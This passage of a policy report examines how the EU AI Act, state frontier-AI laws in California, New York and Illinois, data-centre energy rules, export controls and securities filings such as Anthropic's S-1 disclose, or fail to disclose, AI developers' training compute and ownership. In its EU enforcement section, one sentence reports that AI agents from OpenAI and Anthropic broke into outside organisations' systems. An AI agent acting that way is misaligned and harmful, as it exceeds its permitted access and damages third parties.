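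*Annex XI* (2024) of the AI Act requires providers to document the computing used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. It does not specify how precise the figures must be. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, specifies this in a standard form. Firms that sign the Code must document everything on the form, while other firms must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

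The *Model Documentation Form* indicates who each entry is intended for. Providers must give downstream firms, which build products on the model, the information intended for them without waiting for an official request. National authorities must request theirs through the AI Office.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, model name and release dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
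| Earlier models on which this one is based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Method of estimating training compute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months | No |
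| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |
| Method of estimating training energy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operations needed for a sample task with the finished model | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |
| Hardware needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

Providers do not have to publish any of these entries, though the Code encourages them to consider doing so. The Act requires them to publish a summary of the training content, but this covers the data and not the computing.

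The form's entry on training time comes closest to the information in a cluster report. A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so chip-days divided by calendar days give the average number of chips in use. The 66-day run on 16,000 chips takes about 1.06 million chip-days. The form requires only one significant figure for each number, so the provider could enter 70 days and 1 million chip-days. The AI Office would then calculate an average of about 14,000 chips, but because of rounding, the true average could be anywhere between about 13,000 and 23,000.

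The AI Office could also use chip-days to check the reported training compute. A million chip-days on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second would yield at most 8.6 × 10^25 operations. A reported total of 3.6 × 10^25 implies that the chips reached about 42 per cent of their peak speed, which is plausible. If the implied figure were 90 per cent, the Office would have good reason to question the reported total.

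National authorities would see much less precise compute figures than the AI Office. Models trained with 1.1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations could both appear to them as 10^25. The energy figures might be more useful to them, since these are as precise as the ones the AI Office sees. If two providers used similar chips with similar efficiency, the ratio of their energy use would be close to the ratio of their training compute.

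But a provider can enter "N/A" in the energy field if its cloud company or chip supplier does not give it critical information. The European Commission then plans to estimate the figure itself from what it knows about the computing used. This exception could apply to developers that rent their computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do.

The documentation is also useful for measuring change over time, because providers must update it when the model changes and signatories keep old versions for ten years after placing the model on the market. The entry on earlier models would help an analyst find and remove the double counting that modified models cause.

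However, Oliver and Bommasani explain that each request from the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items "strictly necessary" for the Office's tasks under the Act. The Act's aims are broad and include protecting democracy, but a request made only to measure concentration could be challenged. The Office would have a stronger legal position if it requested compute figures to check a classification and then reused them for a study, though lawyers could dispute the reuse.

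Firms with systemic-risk models also send the AI Office a safety framework and a Model Report, which covers the model's risks and what the firm is doing about them. The *Code of Practice*, as reproduced in an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025), commits signatories to publish summaries of both "as necessary". These summaries may inform readers about safety, but the commitment does not specifically require them to state training compute.

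### Confidentiality

Article 78 of the Act requires those who receive the documentation to keep it confidential, protecting trade secrets and intellectual property in particular, and to secure the files against intruders. The Commission applies the same article to everything it obtains through supervision. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, firms must submit their notifications through EU SEND, a secure government platform, which addresses American trade associations' concern about sending such material by email.

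More people can see the files once the European Commission starts proceedings to fine a provider. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the provider see the documents the Commission relies on, with business secrets blacked out. A few of the provider's outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file, including material from competitors, but they may use it only for the case and may not share it with the provider.

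In proceedings to impose fines, the Commission can also release material that a firm considers confidential if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. It must first warn the firm and give it at least a week to object. This test sounds broader than the American one, which requires a threat to national defence, but it applies only to documents obtained for fine proceedings, so the Commission cannot use it to publish routine notifications.

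### The public list of models

The Act makes one exception to this secrecy that could help outsiders. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while respecting trade secrets. Searches in December 2026 found no official list. Six of the Commission's pages on these rules neither contain nor link to one, including its text of Article 52, its instructions for submitting notifications and its main page on providers' obligations. The Commission may have published the list elsewhere on its site, but members of the public would not find it in the obvious places.

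Two other lists are easy to mistake for it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announces a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Zacherl's edition of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models links to a list of the code's signatories, which names firms rather than models. A firm may sign without having any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

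Article 52(6) does not specify what the list must contain beyond the models themselves. The Commission could comply by publishing only the models' names, without their training compute or dates of notification. It might also leave out models still in training, whose existence could be a trade secret.

Even with a bare list of model names, an outsider could look up each model's provider and count the firms that have at least one. This count would set a minimum for the HHI. If the list included models from ten providers, the index for that group could not be below 1,000. It could be far higher if one or two of the ten used most of the computing power, but the list would not show whether they did.

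### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $10,000 under the American law.

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It adds that the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025, and that most of the relevant ones have signed the Code. The document does not give the number of relevant providers or the number of models they have notified.

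The AI Office first used its formal powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent "simple" requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, companies with systemic-risk models also received questions about their obligations to assess and reduce risks.

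The 30 recipients included providers of smaller general-purpose models, so the figure is not a count of frontier developers. The AI Office must have sorted the companies into two groups to decide which questions to send each one. The number of companies in the systemic-risk group would be one of the simplest useful facts about concentration the Commission could publish, but none of the reports on the requests includes it.

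Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the requests but did not say who had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the dialogue with the companies was continuing. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a news report based partly on the Italian agency ANSA, reports that the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but would not say whether either company had received a request.

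In October, Euronews reported that both companies had received requests after their AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. It said the AI Office had found the documents they had already volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays this report and quotes Virkkunen's remarks about the requests at a summit in Dublin. The quoted remarks name neither company. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round.

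No published account mentions questions about training compute. The AI Office may have asked some, since its requests also covered transparency, which includes technical documentation. But if the Commission will not confirm that two of the best-known developers received a letter, it seems unlikely to release their compute figures voluntarily.

### Models on the market and computing power

The Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market. A firm can place a model there by selling it, giving it away or building it into a product. Using a model only inside the firm also counts, at least if the model is essential to a service for people in the EU or affects their rights. The guidelines leave some doubt about other internal uses, and they do not cover a developer that uses a powerful model only to speed up its own research, for example. The Act does not apply to models that firms develop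 and use solely for scientific research. A developer can also keep a model off the EU market by clearly excluding distribution and use there.

The Act does not require a firm to report its clusters or its total computing power, and the EU's separate database on data-centre energy use does not provide this information either. The documentation form has no field for the location or owner of the chips. The AI Office could estimate how many chips were used for a particular model, but not how many others the firm had.

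A firm's total computing power can far exceed what it uses for a training run that it must notify. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would complete a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations in about 15 hours. In a year they could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations, nearly 600 times as many. Most of that capacity goes to research, serving customers and other work that would never appear in a notification. Two firms could therefore notify models of the same size even if one had ten times as much computing power as the other.

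## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the largest AI models. The laws use computing power to determine which developers they cover, but they don't require any developer to report how much it used. New York and Illinois also require a list of the developer's main owners, which neither the 2023 US executive order nor the EU's AI Act does.

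When Illinois joined California and New York in July 2026, lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). The laws probably cover a much higher share of developers, because a company that sells a model nationwide also sells it in these states. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard for this reason.

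### Which developers the laws cover

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue tests.

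The total computing power includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into separate runs, as it might have under the Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024. But unlike the EU's guidelines, the state laws do not specify how to estimate the total or whether to include the computing power used to generate synthetic data. A developer close to 10^26 operations therefore has some freedom to decide whether the law applies to it, and the states do not collect the figure they would need to check that decision.

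The state laws can apply to developers that have not released a model, whereas the EU's mostly apply to models on the market. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that frontier developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public. A developer that kept its best model for internal use would still have duties in California. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a model trained and used entirely elsewhere.

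The revenue test works with a delay. If a company's revenue rises from $200 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2027. A start-up that funds a very large run with investors' money and has few customers may never become one. It would still have some duties as an ordinary frontier developer, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large ones.

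### What California collects

Large frontier developers in California must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework covers ten topics, including outside assessments and the protection of unreleased model weights. Developers must review it at least once a year.

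Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

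The other documents go to the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

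Few events meet the definition of such an incident. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer could go years without having to file an incident report, so the number of reports would be a poor measure even of how many developers there are.

None of these provisions requires developers to disclose training compute, the number of parameters, the length of the run, or the chips or energy used. The published documents may not even show whether a model is above 10^26 operations, because developers may put the required information in a system card, a longer document about a model's abilities and risks, which they can also publish for smaller models.

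SB 53 does little to ensure that any compute figure a developer volunteers is accurate. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. An inflated figure for training compute would break this rule only if it misled people about one of those subjects.

Two passages in SB 53 come close to addressing concentration. The Legislature's findings list competition among the benefits of greater transparency, but the Act's reporting duties do not address it. The Act also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, must analyze California's existing public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure.

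That analysis could give the state its first overview of who has computing power in California. But this part of the Act takes effect only if the state funds it. The consortium also cannot make companies answer questions, so it would have to rely on figures that companies publish or volunteer, which research groups such as Epoch AI already collect.

### New York's ownership statement

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to publish the same kinds of documents as in California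 and to send the same kinds of reports, again without a compute figure, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has one main addition, a disclosure statement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed one. The statement gives the developer's business names, its main address, its offices in New York and three contacts.

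The statement also covers ownership. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of the developer or did so in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is whoever enjoys the benefits of a holding, even if the shares are in someone else's name. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement has to list only owners of 50 per cent or more.

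Ownership can change a measure of concentration considerably. Five developers of equal size have an HHI of 2,000. If one person controls two of them, an analyst should arguably treat those two as a single firm, and the index becomes

40² + 20² + 20² + 20² = 1,600 + 1,200 = 2,800.

This may matter more than the exact number of companies for the political worry about a few people controlling the strongest systems, and counting models or chips would not reveal the connection.

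The Act requires the list to include only names, not the size of each holding, so an investor with 5 per cent would look the same as one with 49 per cent. It also does not specify whether an "interest" means a share of the profits or of the votes, which can differ a great deal in technology companies. A body that appoints a developer's directors without owning any of its shares would not have to be listed.

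The 50 per cent rule creates another gap. When a private developer goes public, the threshold for disclosing its owners rises from 5 to 50 per cent. Few listed companies have an owner with a stake that large, so this part of the statement will often be empty. American securities law narrows the gap by separately requiring most investors with more than 5 per cent of a listed company to disclose their holdings.

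Developers must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or other information in the statement changes materially. The office should therefore learn of a takeover before the next scheduled renewal.

The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements, leaving out the details of their three contacts. The Act does not make clear whether the list will include owners. Because it excludes only the contacts, the legislature may have expected other parts of the statement to appear, but publishing only company names would also seem to comply.

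In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's AI oversight office had its first full-time employee. By mid-November the office had opened registration, which developers must complete by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November.

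A developer that fails to file or to correct false information can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. The Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one. Reputation may be a stronger reason to register, since anyone will be able to see which well-known developers are missing from the list.

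### How the states divide their costs

New York will charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering its Act, but the Act has no formula for calculating these shares. Illinois has a similar fee and does not define the shares either. The choice of formula could matter for measuring concentration.

Suppose the office costs $4 million a year and three developers have registered. If it divides the cost in proportion to revenue and sends bills for $2 million, $1.2 million and $800,000, the developers' shares of their combined revenue are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Anyone who saw the bills could calculate an HHI of 3,800. If the office instead divides the cost equally, each developer pays about $1.33 million, and the bills show only the number of developers.

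An assessment based on training compute would be the most useful for this purpose, and the office would first have to collect the compute figures. It would also be the hardest to administer, because the Act has no rules for counting operations precisely. Revenue would be a simpler basis, but the Act's list of items for the disclosure statement does not include it. The Act does not provide for publishing the assessment bills, whatever their basis.

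### How Illinois differs

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, and it is the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. Much of the rest of the act is based on the other two states' laws. Its ownership statement is almost word for word the same as New York's, including the thresholds of 5 and 50 per cent, but developers must renew the statement every year. This duty starts on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

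According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which California and New York do not. Researchers could then collect and compare the summaries automatically, but the format does not add any figures on computing power.

The audits respond to a weakness in California's law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes SB 53 for offering no systematic way to verify compliance. California has to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This affects coverage as well as safety, because California has no register of frontier developers. If a company wrongly decides that its model falls below the threshold of 10^26 training operations, the state may never find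 out.

Under Illinois law, an auditor will examine each year whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To confirm that a framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, the auditor would presumably need to know which models exceeded 10^26 operations. The auditor could therefore be the only outsider who sees the compute figures.

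Those figures might not reach the state or the public. The audit report must describe the developer's compliance, its internal controls and the auditor's methods, but it need not state any model's training compute. The developer may also redact the report before publishing it and sending it to the state. Officials can ask for access to the auditor's report, but the developer can redact that version too.

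### Who can see the filings

In Illinois, filings go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Developers report incidents to the state's Attorney General as well.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
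| Ownership statement | No | Every two years, or after a material change | Every year, or after a material change |
| Public list of large developers | Not required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | As in California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
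| State's own annual report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Training compute | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Neither New York nor Illinois lists the ownership statements among its exempt records, so a journalist could request one even if the state published only the developers' names. A developer might still object under the general exceptions in each state's records law, for instance by arguing that its list of investors is a trade secret. The request would be worth making because it could reveal that developers share an owner, which the published list of names would not show.

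New York's exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to summaries filed under section 1421 of the state's business law, but section 1422 requires developers to file them. A court would probably overlook the mistake, since the Act also requires the office to let developers submit the summaries confidentially.

All three states let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A developer that mentioned training compute in its framework could probably redact the figure as a trade secret, though readers might still learn that a figure existed.

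Officials can share some of the filings. California may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, while New York may also pass on summaries of internal-use assessments. Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports with other states. If the states shared ownership statements the same way, they could check whether a developer registered in one state was missing from another, but they still could not compare developers' computing power.

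### The states' own reports

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Neither annual report has to include the number or size of frontier developers.

New York's report could contain more, because it must cover incidents, any other information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and recommended changes to the law. The Illinois law uses almost the same words. An office that had compute figures could argue that the combined total, or the number of developers above some higher level of compute, was relevant to safety. It would have to leave out anything that compromised a developer's trade secrets.

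By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. These recommendations could lead to changes in which firms the law covers, even if the 10^26 threshold still captures the leading models. The department must also consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law applies to it. Under the present definition they often can't, because training compute is usually secret. Requiring developers to publish the figure would be one remedy.

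*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. It views the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the companies claim. The report is more hopeful about verification than Americans for Responsible Innovation is, but it also calls for a stronger evaluation system and for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents.

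More than ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover. Until it does, even a count of covered developers will be provisional. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

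### What a list of developers can show

New York and Illinois should soon have official lists of the firms that train frontier models. The EU's AI Act also requires such a list, but the EU had not visibly published one by December 2026. These lists would give only a minimum for the HHI. With eight developers, the minimum is 1,250, which applies if their shares are equal. If one had used 10^27 operations for its largest model and the other seven 1.1 × 10^26 each, the HHI would be about 3,460.

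Changes in the list would also be hard to interpret. A ninth name might mean that a new competitor had reached the frontier, or only that a company that had trained a frontier model two years earlier had now passed $500 million in revenue. A developer could also drop off the list because its revenue fell, even if it kept all its chips. The ownership statements would help identify mergers, but they would not show when one company rents computing power from another. For example, Anthropic's lease of xAI's Colossus 1 did not change who owned either company.

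New York could collect the missing figures without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad, and the Act requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office". The office may also consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A question about training compute would fit this purpose well, because training compute determines whether the law applies to a developer. A question about a company's total stock of chips would be easier to challenge, because the Act doesn't mention clusters.

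The Illinois agency has similar power over the contents of its own statement. California has no such form, and SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incidents. A similar requirement there would probably need legislation.

A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits and might let the state limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). To enforce such a limit, officials would need to know how much computing power each company has.

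## Other compulsory disclosures about data centres, chips and contracts

Companies that own or rent AI chips also have to report under laws on energy, exports and the sale of shares. Some of these reports include information that the state AI laws don't require, such as a site's electrical capacity or the price of a contract for computing power. South Korea and China also have AI laws that require filings.

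### Data-centre energy reporting

The EU's energy database covers much smaller sites than the 2023 American order did. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report on them every May. Installed IT power is the combined rating of the servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so a site reaches the threshold with fewer than 400 H100s. The American order's cluster threshold was about 100,000 H100s.

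Operators give the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date. They also report its installed power, floor area, energy and water use, waste heat and network traffic for the previous calendar year. The form has no field for the number or type of AI chips. It asks for server capacity, but operators calculate this with a benchmark for general-purpose processors.

The reports have no field for tenants either. In a colocation data centre, where customers install their own machines, the operator reports for the whole building and may collect the customers' figures through an anonymous system. A developer could therefore rent space in ten European data centres without being named in any of their reports.

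The Commission can see every report, and each member state can see those for its own territory. Since each report includes the site's owner and power, the Commission could already work out owners' shares of European data-centre capacity. But these shares would cover email, banking and other uses as well as AI, because the form does not separate them.

The European Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the EU, in an online dashboard. These include the number of data centres, their installed power, and their energy and water use. The largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, so an 11-megawatt building and a one-gigawatt AI campus fall into the same category.

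Article 5(5) of the regulation makes the figures for individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the clause to lobbying by Microsoft and DigitalEurope, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* reports that Microsoft said it was worried competitors could obtain confidential data through access requests, and that the Commission rejected other changes Microsoft and DigitalEurope had suggested. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026).

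The reports are also incomplete. Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre research and certification company, found that 27 per cent of the reporting facilities in the Dutch figures, with 48 per cent of the floor space, had not given their energy use. Those facilities were therefore about two and a half times as large, on average, as the rest. This gap is especially bad for measuring concentration, which depends mostly on the largest sites. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that confidentiality concerns had compromised the second round of reporting.

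In September 2026, the Commission proposed public labels rating individual data centres above 500 kilowatts. The first labels should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). They would cover matters such as energy use, water use and the reuse of waste heat, so they might help outsiders identify large sites but not the AI developers inside them.

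The United States has only a pilot so far. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, started three studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy use, site and servers of at least one data centre. A company with 30 data centres could comply by describing one of them, so the answers cannot be added up into company totals.

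Companies do not have to answer EIA's pilot surveys, as the agency confirmed in an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren. EIA plans to replace the pilots with a compulsory survey after public comment, according to Warren's office (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require such a survey, and argues in *Information is Power* (2026) that researchers now have to reconstruct electricity use from inadequate data.

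### Foreign cloud customers and chip exports

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The 2023 order had called for this rule, with a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cloud company would have had 15 days to send Commerce the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the run's start and end dates, and the type of chip.

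Officials could have used those fields to estimate how many chips the customer had rented, by rearranging the hardware formula from the introduction:

N = C ÷ (L × H × U)

A 90-day run of 10^26 operations on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 32,000 chips. The department did not plan to publish the reports, and it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

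The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, could have produced better data on American companies. This export-control rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world, and to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large cloud companies could obtain a general authorisation instead of applying for each shipment, but they then had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and 18 close partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.

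These limits are percentages of a company's total computing power, so the Bureau could not have checked them without knowing that total. A company with a million chips, for example, could have placed up to 70,000 of them in India. The Bureau would have obtained comparable totals for several of the largest owners, but would not have had to publish them. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

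Older export controls still require licences for advanced chips going to certain countries, including China. The exporter tells the Bureau the chips' buyer, end user, quantity, price and purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps applications confidential unless the government decides that release is in the national interest. The Bureau publishes only statistics, such as totals by country.

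Even officials with full access to export licence records could not measure concentration from them alone. An American company doesn't need an export licence to buy chips for a site in Texas, so the records omit most of the largest clusters. A licence also permits a sale without requiring it, and the exporter may ship fewer chips than the licence allows.

### What companies tell investors

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and listed companies must then report every quarter. They disclose their revenue, capital spending, leases and any contracts that matter greatly to the business. The SEC puts the filings online, although companies can black out some terms of the contracts they attach. Listed cloud companies have filed such reports for years, but frontier developers have only recently started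 to.

Anthropic published its S-1 registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times in November. The statement lists Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power and how much it has promised to pay them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the 2 November amendment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the maximum payments to SpaceX, which owns xAI.

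| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | About $33 billion |

The averages assume that Anthropic spends evenly over each contract, which is unlikely. Still, SpaceX could receive about as much each year as the minimum payments to the other three combined. Anthropic therefore depends on the owner of another frontier developer for a large part of its computing power. This matters for the political worry about concentration, because a supplier can affect what its customer can build. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with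 it and could put their own computing needs first.

Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. Forlini's range for October was $542 billion to $567 billion, but Sean reports $895.4 billion from the amendment a week later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $900.9 billion from 10 November. These totals cover different sets of contracts. Forlini's includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of computing that starts between 2028 and 2031, while the $895.4 billion excludes a Google deal of the same size and dates. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) shows that including chip leases also raises the total considerably.

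Almost a quarter of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments is conditional or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). EconoTimes says $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That figure is a better guide to Anthropic's present size than the total.

Capital spending, which analysts often use to compare technology companies, would be a poor guide to computing power because leased chips and buildings appear in other companies' accounts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

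The filing also suggests how Anthropic uses its computing power. Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. If these sums are separate, research took about four fifths of the total. But Forlini puts the cost of computing in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, so separate sums would mean that Anthropic spent more on computing in the first quarter than in the second, when revenue more than doubled. The two sums may overlap, so the split needs checking against the accounts.

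The S-1 is more informative about control than the ownership statements that New York and Illinois will collect. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust generally elects a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Neither holding carries any economic rights, so the states' lists might omit both. Business partners own most of the non-voting ordinary shares.

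Suppliers' filings also disclose information about the same contracts. SpaceX revealed in its share prospectus that Anthropic was paying it $15 billion a year, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. The later deals raised that total. Amazon reported a backlog of about $578 billion in cloud orders at the end of September, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals 19 per cent of it.

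An outsider can use such filings to study a developer that has no listed shares. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced many of Anthropic's deals this way, and Amazon's $8 billion investment in the company. The method can miss deals because a supplier need not describe every contract. For example, Cape Fear Advisors could not find Anthropic's deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company, in CoreWeave's SEC filings.

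*Anthropic IPO*, a page from the consumer guide Financer, reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company should therefore now have to report every quarter, while a private rival can still keep its accounts confidential.

### From megawatts to chips

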